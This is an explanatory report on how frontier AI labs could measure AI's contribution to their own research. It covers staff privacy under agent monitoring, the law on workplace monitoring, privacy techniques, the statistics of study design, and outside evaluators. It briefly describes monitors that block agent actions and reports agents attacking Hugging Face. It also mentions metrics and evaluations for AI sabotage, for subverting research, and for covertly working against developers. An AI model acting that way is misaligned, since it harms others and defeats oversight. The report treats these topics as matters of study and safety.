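Labs have to keep some records to monitor their agents, whether or not anyone wants to measure research. OpenAI expanded the coverage of its monitoring systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face. At Anthropic, a monitor checks every action by an agent on the main internal platform before it takes effect, and a second system examines the activity afterwards.

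Raj reports that the first monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions in August, or at least 21,000 actions. The second monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, reach a human.

A log kept to catch agents stealing data also records who launched each agent, when, on which project and with what instructions. A manager could use the same log to count each team member's agent hours, or to list the people whose agents were blocked most often. Frequent blocks may mean that someone is careless, or that their job is to test safeguards.

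Staff can't reasonably opt out of this monitoring, because a dangerous agent would do the most harm from an unmonitored account. They have to accept the log for safety, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to its use for productivity statistics, still less for promotions. Privacy lawyers call this drift from one use to another "function creep". Companies are easily tempted into it because they already have the data.

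More people are reading these records, too. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its employees get. METR has already seen internal data and interviewed staff for its review. Sam McCandlish gave two reasons for redacting so much of the result. Neither concerned the privacy of the people in the data, which would be a third reason.

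### Meta's keystroke programme

The largest dispute of 2026 over recording staff at an AI company was about training data, not productivity. In April, Meta told its US employees that it would install software on their work computers to log mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take occasional screenshots. The programme, called the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to teach AI agents how people use computers. Meta said it wouldn't use the data to evaluate performance.

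A pop-up asked Meta staff to enable the tool, but when one employee asked how to opt out, the company's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, replied that they couldn't on a work laptop. Entrepreneur's *'This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable'* takes its title from the top-rated comment under the announcement. The approved programs included Metamate, Meta's internal AI assistant, so the tool could record what staff asked a model as well as their mouse movements.

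The recording also went further than the first description suggested, covering more than 200 apps and websites and the contents of emails and messages that colleagues abroad sent to people in the US, as Jacobs reported in *Meta's AI training effort is capturing employee emails and browsing history*. Some employees' analyses found that it also logged browsing history, clipboard use, code changes and when computers went to sleep. A Meta spokesperson called those claims "fundamentally inaccurate" but didn't address the technical details.

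More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request an exemption, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. Also in June, Meta paused the whole programme because the collected data had become visible across the company, as TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reported. In mid-September the programme was still suspended, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

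Meta may well have meant its promise about performance reviews, but that promise covered how the data would be used. It did not protect an employee whose colleagues could suddenly see her data. A developer that builds a linked dataset takes on the same risk, and its dataset would also contain everyone's crashed runs and failed ideas.

### What the law allows

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an employer has to specify why it collects personal data, collect no more than it needs for that purpose, and not reuse the data for an incompatible one. The regulation treats reuse for statistics as compatible if the employer adds safeguards, and its preamble says that nobody should use the statistical results to support decisions about a particular person. A developer could therefore probably use its agent-monitoring logs to chart experiments per agent hour, but it would need a separate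 justification to use them in an employee's annual review.

Staff can also ask for a copy of the data an employer holds about them, which would normally include a model's rating of their expertise. It is difficult for an employer to rely on consent, because European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer.

Italy bars employers from using electronic monitoring to track productivity, and German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional cases, such as suspicion of a serious crime, according to Artvoice's *Meta Is Recording Its Employees' Keystrokes And Mouse Clicks To Train AI* (2026). The article also cites Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, who thinks a programme like Meta's would probably violate the GDPR.

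In Germany, if staff have elected a works council, the council has a legal right to co-decide on any technical system designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. Courts apply this right to any system capable of such monitoring. A table linking agent sessions to milestones would almost certainly qualify, whatever the company intended to do with it.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, which include how someone types but not what the words mean. The ban therefore covers a lab's use of a model to detect staff frustration from typing rhythm, but not from the wording of an angry prompt.

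The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk. Employers who use such a system will have to assign a competent person to oversee it, keep its logs, and tell the affected workers and their representatives before using it. These duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed high-risk duties in July, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those for systems used in employment now apply from 2 December 2027. Anthropic's index rates tasks, so it might not count as high-risk if nobody could trace a rating to a person, but it probably would if the ratings were grouped by employee.

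The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, kept its own version of the GDPR. Under the data regulator's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers, employers should explain what they monitor and why, choose the least intrusive method that works, and assess the risks before any monitoring that is likely to be high-risk. They should monitor workers secretly only in exceptional circumstances.

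American law mostly requires employers to give notice of monitoring. Since 2022, New York State has required private employers that monitor email, phone or internet use to tell new staff in writing and get an acknowledgement, but the law doesn't limit what they record. New York City requires an independent bias audit of automated tools that substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions, so the rule could cover a score computed from usage logs if managers used it to choose whom to promote.

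California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, goes further. Since 2023 its privacy act has given employees of larger companies the right to see, correct and, with exceptions, delete the data their employer holds about them. Newer regulations require a risk assessment before a company uses automated processing to infer someone's performance at work from systematic observation, which would probably cover using a model to read agent transcripts. From January 2027 companies that let software replace human judgement in decisions such as promotion or dismissal must also tell staff beforehand and explain the decision on request.

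For a developer with offices in several countries, building one dataset that meets the European rules would be simpler than keeping a separate one for each country. Staff who move between offices or work with colleagues abroad wouldn't then fall under two regimes in the same chat.

### Pseudonyms and group sizes

The first technical protection most companies use is a pseudonym. The analyst sees "researcher 4417" instead of petra.k, and somebody else holds the list that links the two. Because the number stays the same from week to week, the analyst can still compare Petra's weeks of heavy AI use with her weeks of light use.

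The keys that link the records can also identify the person behind a pseudonym. The row for 4417 contains commit a1, and anyone with access to the code repository can look up who wrote it. Exact launch times also identify her, because the scheduler lists who launched which job. The company should therefore join the records inside a restricted system, then delete the commit hashes and job numbers and replace exact times with weeks before analysts see the table. Even then, a colleague could recognise the only person who worked on a maths filter that month.

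Another protection is a minimum group size. OpenAI's cut-off of 50 sessions and 50 users in its chart of task success works as one, although OpenAI gave no reason for it and may only have wanted to avoid unreliable small samples. The limit on users is needed because one busy researcher could produce 50 sessions in a couple of weeks, so a limit on sessions alone could leave a point on the chart that described one person.

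A minimum group size doesn't stop someone from working out one person's figures by subtraction. Suppose a dashboard shows that a team of ten spends an average of $620 a day on agents. One person leaves, and the average for the other nine is $580. If those nine are spending the same as before, the person who left was spending $980 a day.

10 × $620 − 9 × $580 = $6,200 − $5,220 = $980

If the other nine people on the team spent the same as before, the person who left was spending $980 a day. When two charts cover the same week, one for the whole team and one without its manager, the difference is exactly what the manager spent. A minimum group size of five wouldn't prevent this, since both groups are large enough. A minimum of 50 wouldn't either if the groups had 60 and 59 people.

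Rounding hides one person's figure better in a large group. If the company rounds both averages to the nearest $10, the estimate for one member of the ten-person team is still within $95 of the actual figure. With groups of 60 and 59 people, it could be off by as much as $595. The most effective protection is to publish figures for fixed groups on fixed dates, and never for two groups that differ by a few people.

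Percentiles can also identify individuals when the group is small. The 90th-percentile spending that OpenAI published, $23,000 a day, covers its whole research organisation and identifies nobody. In a team of ten, the 90th percentile is roughly what the second-heaviest user spends, and the team will know who that is.

### Summaries written by a model

Anthropic analyses its customers' conversations with a system called Clio, which it described in 2024. A model first extracts the general topic of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system then groups similar conversations, drops groups with too few people, and has a model write a title and description for each remaining group. Another model checks these descriptions for private information. Analysts see the groups but not the conversations. According to SMARTmania's *Revoluce (zatím) odložena*, Clio matched about a million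 conversations to the roughly 20,000 work tasks in O\*NET for Anthropic's first economic index, then grouped the tasks into occupations.

OpenAI uses a comparable method for its public statistics on ChatGPT. It removes personal details from the messages and uses automated classifiers to label the messages, and its researchers don't view the raw text.

These methods suit a customer base of millions better than a staff of hundreds. With a million conversations, a group about cleaning training data could include thousands of people, but with 300 researchers it might include only six. If each group had to include at least 50 people, the system would have to merge those six into a group as broad as "work on data", which might be too vague to link to any milestone. A company could instead set a lower minimum for internal analysis and a higher one for anything it publishes.

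Clio limits what people see, but a model still has to read everything to write the summaries, so Clio doesn't help someone who objects to a machine reading her messages.

### Adding noise

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. The company adds random noise to each figure before releasing it, enough that the result would look much the same whether or not any one person was in the data. For a standard kind of noise, called Laplace noise,

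scale of noise = most that one person can change the figure ÷ ε

The privacy parameter is ε (epsilon), and a smaller value protects people more. One person can change a count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.5 the noise has a scale of 2 and stays within 6 of zero about 95% of the time.

| People who used agents overnight | Released figure, 95% of the time | Largest usual error |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 to 14 | 75% |
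| 800 | 794 to 806 | 0.75% |

The noise hides the count for the team of eight but barely changes the count for the 800. Including or excluding one person changes the chance of releasing any particular figure by a factor of at most e^0.5, or 1.65. So if a manager starts out thinking it equally likely that Petra did or didn't use agents overnight, the released count can make him at most 62% sure either way.

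A spending total needs far more noise than a count, because one person can change the total by thousands of dollars. If the company caps each person's recorded spending at $25,000 a day, a little above OpenAI's 90th percentile, and sets ε = 0.5, the noise on the total has a scale of $50,000. The resulting error in the average has a scale of about $63 for a group of 800 people. For a group of ten, the scale is $5,000, twice what OpenAI's median researcher spends in a day.

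The privacy loss from repeated releases adds up. If the company publishes the overnight count every week with ε = 0.5, a year's figures together have an ε of up to 26, which guarantees almost no privacy. Keeping the year's total at 0.5 would require noise with a scale of 104 every week, and a true count of 800 could then be published as anything from about 490 to 1,110. A company has to decide in advance how many figures it will release, and quarterly figures reduce privacy much less than weekly ones.

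Differential privacy works well for a developer's company-wide charts but badly for comparisons among its teams. It also doesn't protect the raw logs from anyone who can open them.

### How people behave under observation

In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), the management researcher Ethan Bernstein describes an experiment at a Chinese mobile phone factory. He had curtains hung around some of the production lines so that managers couldn't watch the workers from the floor, and output on those lines rose by 10–15%. The workers had been hiding useful shortcuts when managers were near, and the curtains let them use the shortcuts and experiment together. Researchers need to try things that look foolish at first more than assembly workers do, though the result may not carry over to them.

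Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) combined 70 samples of employees and found that electronic monitoring had essentially no relation to performance (a correlation of −0.01). It was associated with slightly more stress (0.11) and slightly less job satisfaction (−0.10), explaining about 1% of the differences between people in each. These averages can hide wide variation, because the samples mix very different kinds of monitoring and reasons for it.

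Staff would most likely respond to a linkage study by avoiding the monitored tools. Meta promised not to track employees' phones, so anybody with a private question knew they could use their phone. If researchers at a frontier developer start asking their awkward questions on personal accounts, the logs would lose the sessions in which people are confused or stuck, and AI-assisted work would look smoother than it is.

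De Stefano objected more broadly, in Meta's case, that knowing about this kind of monitoring shifts power at work towards the employer. That shift could matter more at a company whose staff are expected to speak up if its technology looks dangerous.

### The case for measuring, and ways to limit it

Still, the argument for collecting these data is strong. OpenAI wants the law to require it, and McCandlish argues, in the post that ETV Bharat quotes, that reviewers with more access form a clearer picture. If AI research is speeding up as much as METR estimates, not knowing harms everyone, while the loss of privacy affects a few thousand well-paid people who can find other jobs more easily than most. That last point justifies some monitoring, but no more than the measurement needs.

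Most of the published figures required little data about individual staff. By counting posts in a help channel, OpenAI could show that researchers were asking colleagues fewer questions without analysing who had stopped asking. Its November update reported that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, which gives outsiders important information about the company's priorities without describing any individual.

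Asking staff for consent can bias the data, though it seems the fairest approach. Suppose 100 heavy users and 100 light users of AI are equally productive, with half of each group producing four results a quarter and half producing two. Among the heavy users, 80% of the more productive half agree to take part but only 40% of the other half do, because people with a large AI bill and little to show for it would rather stay out. Light users agree at the same rate in both halves. The heavy users in the study then average 3.3 results against 3.0 for the light users, which looks like an 11% gain from AI even though the full groups are equally productive. Consent works better for more sensitive data, such as the text of chats, if the company can use metadata to check how the volunteers differ from everyone else.

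Releasing only team-level results avoids that bias, because everyone stays in the dataset. The analyst can still compare each person's weeks under a pseudonym inside the restricted system, and publish one estimate for everybody. Outsiders can't redo the analysis with different choices, so they might ask for a trusted evaluator to rerun it on the original records.

A ban on using the data in performance reviews does the most good for the least burden, since it also helps keep the data accurate. Staff who know that nobody will judge them by their token count have less reason to inflate it. At Amazon, staff suspected that managers were looking at token counts despite the company's assurances, which suggests that a written promise isn't enough. Managers should have no access to the person-level table, and the lab should log every query to it and let staff representatives inspect the log.

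The ban needs one exception. If a monitor finds that an employee has told an agent to copy a model's weights or disable a safeguard, the security team needs to know who it was. At Anthropic's August rate, about 50 cases a week reach human reviewers. A developer could keep names sealed in all other cases, require two people to approve unsealing a name, and tell the employee afterwards unless an investigation is still under way.

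## How could a lab run a linkage study that outsiders can believe?

To detect a doubling of research speed, a study needs about 65 milestones. To detect a gain of 20%, it needs about 940. These totals assume two groups with equal research time, one using more AI than the other. They also assume the usual settings for such studies, which are an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none (a 5% significance level). The formula is

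milestones needed in total = 31.4 ÷ (ln *r*)²

where *r* is the speed-up and ln is the natural logarithm.

The 31.4 comes from chance variation in the milestone counts. If milestones arrive independently, the logarithm of a count has a variance of about 1 divided by the count. The log of the speed-up is the difference between two such logarithms, so their variances add. If each group produces about half of the *M* milestones, the sum is 2/*M* + 2/*M*, or 4/*M*, and the standard error (the typical chance error in the estimate) is 2/√*M*. An estimate is significant at the 5% level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to pass that threshold 80% of the time, the true value must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 from zero. So ln *r* = 2.80 × 2/√*M*, and solving for *M* gives the formula.

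| True speed-up | Milestones needed in total |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 16 |
| 2 times | 65 |
| 1.5 times | 190 |
| 1.2 times | 940 |
| 1.1 times | 3,460 |

The formula gives a slightly low number for large speed-ups, because the slower group produces fewer than half of the milestones. For a doubling of speed, the corrected number is about 73.

Few lists of finished research are that long. The NanoGPT speedrun produced 77 records in almost two years, and Barnett's list of innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 has 36 entries.

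A study that is too small also tends to exaggerate any significant effect it finds. Suppose AI speeds up research by 20% and the study collects 65 milestones. The study will find a statistically significant effect only about one time in nine, and almost every time it does, it will estimate a speed-up of 63% or more. If companies published only their significant results, readers would think that AI helped at least three times as much as it did.

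### Milestones come in clusters

One good idea can produce several milestones in a month, and some teams are faster than others with or without AI. If the company gives AI to whole teams, those differences add to the chance error, and the study needs more milestones by a factor of

1 + μ × k

where μ is the average number of milestones per team during the study and *k* measures how much the teams' underlying speeds vary. If the typical spread is 50% of the average, *k* is 0.5², or 0.25. With eight milestones per team the factor is 3, so detecting a doubling takes about 195 milestones and detecting a 20% gain takes about 2,800.

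This example assumes a company has 20 teams like the invented one in the milestone funnel before it had agents. For a year, ten of them use AI and ten don't. The last three columns give the smallest speed-up that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Stage counted | Milestones in a year | Independent milestones | Teams vary by 50% | Teams vary by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched | 16,000 | 1.05 | 1.87 | 1.29 |
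| Completed | 9,600 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.29 |
| Decisive | 2,400 | 1.12 | 1.89 | 1.32 |
| Adopted | 480 | 1.29 | 1.97 | 1.43 |
| Shipped | 160 | 1.56 | 2.15 | 1.66 |

When teams vary by 50%, counting 16,000 launches instead of 160 shipped results hardly helps, because the study still has only 20 teams. Comparing each team with its own past output removes the steady part of the variation, which might bring it down to 20%. The 20% column assumes the analyst knows each team's usual speed exactly. That is optimistic for shipped results, because eight per team a year are too few for a good estimate.

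### Stand-ins, pooling and delay

A company that can't wait for shipped results can count an earlier stage of the funnel as a stand-in, as doctors measure blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes. The stand-in is reliable only if AI leaves the later survival rate unchanged, because

speed-up in the later stage = speed-up in the stand-in × change in the survival rate between them

In the invented funnel, launches tripled, but the share that led to an adopted change fell to 39% of its old level, so adopted changes rose 17% (3 × 0.39 = 1.17). Launches are therefore a poor proxy for adopted changes. Decisive results look like a good one, because they rose 20% and the share that led to an adopted change barely fell, to 97% of its old level.

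The team had just six adopted changes before and seven after, too few to show whether the survival rate really changed. The new rate could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.6 times the old one. Pooling a year's data from all 20 teams would narrow this to within about 17% either way, if milestones were independent. So a company has to collect many of the later milestones before it can trust the earlier ones as a stand-in. The stand-in gives it an answer sooner, which the later counts then confirm or correct. The company should also repeat the test after every big change in its tools, since a stand-in that worked when people launched every experiment may fail once agents do.

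Pooling helps with small numbers too. Suppose the company repeats the lottery for early access with each new internal model. The 20 teams would produce about 185 decisive results in the four weeks, roughly enough to detect a 50% gain. A 20% gain would take about five lotteries, and more if the results cluster by team. Each lottery's estimate should count in proportion to its number of milestones:

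| Lottery | Milestones | Estimated speed-up | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 | 1.40 | 1.05 to 1.88 |
| Second | 200 | 1.10 | 0.83 to 1.45 |
| Third | 160 | 1.30 | 0.95 to 1.77 |
| All three | 540 | 1.25 | 1.06 to 1.48 |

(The analyst averages the logarithms of the ratios.) A company that published only the first lottery's result would report a 40% gain, when its best estimate from all three is 25%.

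Teams adopt changes some time after launching the experiments behind them, so the study needs a model of that delay. Suppose past records show that teams adopt 20% of their eventual changes within a quarter of launching the experiment. If a team has adopted three changes from last quarter's experiments, the analyst can project an eventual total of 3 ÷ 0.2, or 15, though chance alone could put the figure anywhere from 3 to 44. The projection will also be wrong if AI shortens the delay. If teams with AI adopt 40% of their changes in the first quarter, three early changes point to a total of about 7.5, so using the old 20% figure would double the projection and overstate the effect of AI. The study should therefore estimate the delay separately for teams with and without AI.

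### A protocol

The company should write down the whole study before it has any data, and lodge a dated copy with somebody outside. For the lottery, the plan might look like this:

| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Question | Do teams with the new model produce more decisive results? |
| Main count | Experiments that changed a decision the team had written down beforehand |
| Comparison | Teams with and without early access, drawn by lot |
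| Window | Launched during the four weeks, with a verdict by week eight |
| Exclusions | Runs lost to outages, listed by someone who doesn't know which teams had access |
| Quality check | Rerun one in ten of the positive results, chosen at random |
| Analysis | One regression with each team's previous output as a control |
| End | After the fifth lottery, whatever the results |

Unless a lab fixes its analysis in advance, its analysts are free to choose which result to report. METR's estimates for Anthropic ran from 1.1 to 2.9, and a company with a similar range could quote either end. Fixing the end date in advance also limits this freedom. If a company checks its results four times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as one is significant, its chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist rises from 5% to about 13%.

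The list of tasks should stay fixed throughout the study, as it did in Anthropic's automation index. If a model sorts the experiments, its version should stay fixed too. If the version does change, the new one should re-label a sample of the old experiments so that the analyst can measure how the labels differ.

Staff should check the model's labels without seeing them, because people who see a rating tend to drift towards it. Agreement alone isn't enough, as the earlier comparison of Claude's ratings with employees' showed. The study needs the rate of each kind of mistake. In the invented funnel, the team had 30 decisive results out of 120 completed experiments before it used agents and 36 out of 330 afterwards. Suppose a model assigned those labels, and staff working blind find that it misses 20% of the decisive results and wrongly marks 3% of the others as decisive. Then

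true share = (labelled share − 0.03) ÷ (1 − 0.20 − 0.03)

This gives about 34 decisive results in both quarters, so the 20% gain disappears. The model was equally accurate in both quarters, but agents gave it many more ordinary experiments in the second, so it mislabeled more of them as decisive.

Every count also needs a quality check. Chan and colleagues suggest drawing random samples of code changes, analyses and training-run logs, and recording who reviewed each one, what defects it had and when somebody found them. They warn that existing checks may be better at catching human mistakes than AI ones, so a low defect count for AI's work could be misleading.

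Finally, the company should report every result in the plan, including the stages where nothing changed. When it can't publish everything, it can say what is missing. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and other evaluators could do the same.

### Who could check it

An outside evaluator would need the study plan, the raw records, the right to rerun the analysis, and private conversations with staff. Some checks take little work. For example, if an evaluator picks 60 milestones at random, traces each to the original job or code change, and finds no errors, the error rate in the whole list is probably below 5%.

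In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside assessment.

In mid-October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly matching what its own risk assessment teams have. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise those redactions in public without revealing what they hide. Anthropic is also developing two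 lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November. The table lists the arrangements at both companies.

| Developer | Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
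| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training runs, for debugging and alignment |
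| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in the largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's four assignments, none of which covers the pace of research or AI's contribution to it. OpenAI offers evaluators access to source code, training data and monitoring systems where their work requires it, so they may see some of the records a linkage study uses, but nobody has asked them to link those records. METR is better placed at Anthropic, but even there, a team that can't see model architecture could count adopted changes but would struggle to judge whether two of them were the same idea.

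Critics say OpenAI's programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) praised the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms didn't meet the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site pilot, which is shorter than the delay between Petra's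 small gain and the adoption of her filter.

The Slack restriction would matter a lot for a linkage study, because chat may contain much of what never reaches the logs, such as who had an idea and why a team dropped it.

METR's November report on acceleration is the closest thing to an outside check of AI's effect on research. Sam McCandlish wrote, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat, that the work began well before Anthropic's embedding programme and is separate from it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

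The reviewers are also not fully independent. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. METR runs on donations, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that it uses tokens from AI companies for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. It could lose those tokens if a company ended the relationship. If a government agency or an industry body picked the evaluators, no developer could drop one for an unwelcome result.

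### Fourteen metrics from GovAI

Evaluators and governments would also need to know what to ask for. Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed 14 metrics in March 2026 and judged how easy each would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

| | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's scores on tests of research tasks | High | Low |
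| 2 | Trials comparing AI, people, and people with AI | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 3 | Tests of whether oversight catches deliberate sabotage by AI | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4 | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| 5 | Yearly fall in compute needed for the same performance | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6 | Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
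| 7 | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| 8 | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9 | Defects in AI's work, by level of oversight | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10 | Incidents of AI subverting research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11 | Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
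| 12 | How compute divides among activities | Moderate to high | High |
| 13 | Compute's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| 14 | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

For companies that want to start now, Chan and colleagues recommend staff surveys and tests of research tasks, which can show whether safety research is speeding up as much as other research. To track the extent of automation, they suggest headcount, the division of compute and compute's share of spending, most of which companies already record. For oversight, they suggest starting with high-stakes decisions, researchers' time and permission lists. The first is a little odd as a starting point because they rate data on it as hard to collect.

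One proposal would have governments set up confidential reporting on high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, how compute is divided, and compute's share of spending, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals protect confidentiality less than they seem to because there are so few frontier developers. If three companies report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the sum of the other two.

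None of the 14 metrics links AI use to research milestones, but several would supply some of the data needed to do so. These include compute and headcount, which are the main confounders, and defect rates, which are a check on quality. The metric on high-stakes decisions could fill the biggest gap in the logs. Chan and colleagues suggest adding a short survey to the sign-off for a training run, asking whether AI proposed the options, analysed the data or made a recommendation that people adopted. If Petra's manager had filled one in on Friday, there would be a record of the decision to run a larger test. The time metric would be harder to introduce because it relies on software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen, and staff who remember Meta's keystroke programme may refuse it.

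Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the metrics measure automation after it has happened. If one human task holds up all the others, automating it could greatly speed up research while barely changing the metrics. Companies might also understate automation for fear of government intervention, so Chan and colleagues suggest paying outside organisations to collect some of the data using a standard method.

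### CSET's indicators

Toner and colleagues, who held a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compiled a list of indicators that overlaps with GovAI's. It covers broad abilities that AI would need to automate research, benchmarks of research tasks, and signs of automation inside companies. They marked which indicators seemed easiest to collect and which seemed most valuable.

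| | Most valuable | Not marked as most valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest to collect | Length of tasks AI can do; pace of research progress; researchers' impressions | Benchmarks for engineering and for running experiments; gap between internal and released models |
| Harder | "Messy" tasks without clear goals; learning on the fly; size and sophistication of tasks people hand to AI | Benchmarks for ideas and for strategy; spending; hiring; new kinds of research task |

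Linked records would help most in measuring the size of delegated tasks, because usage telemetry shows what people hand over to AI and milestones show what came of it. One measure Toner and colleagues suggest is the share of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. A company could judge this whenever it adopts a change, though it would face all the problems of dividing credit.

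They also describe two tiers of disclosure, with detailed figures going to government and general ones to the public. But they warn that strict legal duties could backfire. Some workshop participants with government experience said that companies already share information informally, and that lawyers might take over those conversations if sharing became a legal requirement. The warning is reasonable, but the public can't check what companies share informally.

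### Trade secrets, cost and ageing definitions

A developer could object, as McCandlish did in defending Anthropic's redactions, that a fuller account would help its rivals. A linkage study can avoid most of this risk by publishing the speed-up, its uncertainty interval and the number of milestones, without naming a technique. Breakdowns by type of work are riskier, because a competitor who learned that AI made data work four times as fast but didn't help with model design would know where to use its own agents. The developer could give those figures only to an evaluator, who would confirm publicly that the developer had carried out each planned analysis and reported the main one correctly.

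The costs of a linkage study can include evaluators' time, delayed access to new models for some teams, and the work of linking the company's systems. METR's inquiry at Anthropic took roughly 27 working weeks of staff time. The evaluators' pay for that time was probably of the same order as the $330,000 or so of AI that OpenAI's median researcher would use over the same period at October's list prices. If a new model raises output by 10% and half the teams get it four weeks late, the company loses about 0.4% of a year's research. Linking the systems would cost more than the evaluators or the delay, but a company has to do most of that work only once.

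The hardest problem is that definitions go out of date. As agents take over steps, "an experiment" may come to mean a thousand small runs that no person chose, and a fixed list of milestones will describe work that nobody does any more. When people's buying habits change, statisticians update a price index by measuring one period with both the old basket of goods and the new one. A lab could do the same with milestones. Suppose the old definition counts 400 milestones in 2026 and 500 in 2027, and a new one counts 800 in 2027 and 1,000 in 2028. Growth was 25% each year, or 56% over the two years, whereas comparing 1,000 directly with 400 would have given 150%.

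Chaining can't restore a comparison group once every team works with agents. To measure AI's whole contribution, a developer has to record a baseline while some researchers still work without agents, if any do.
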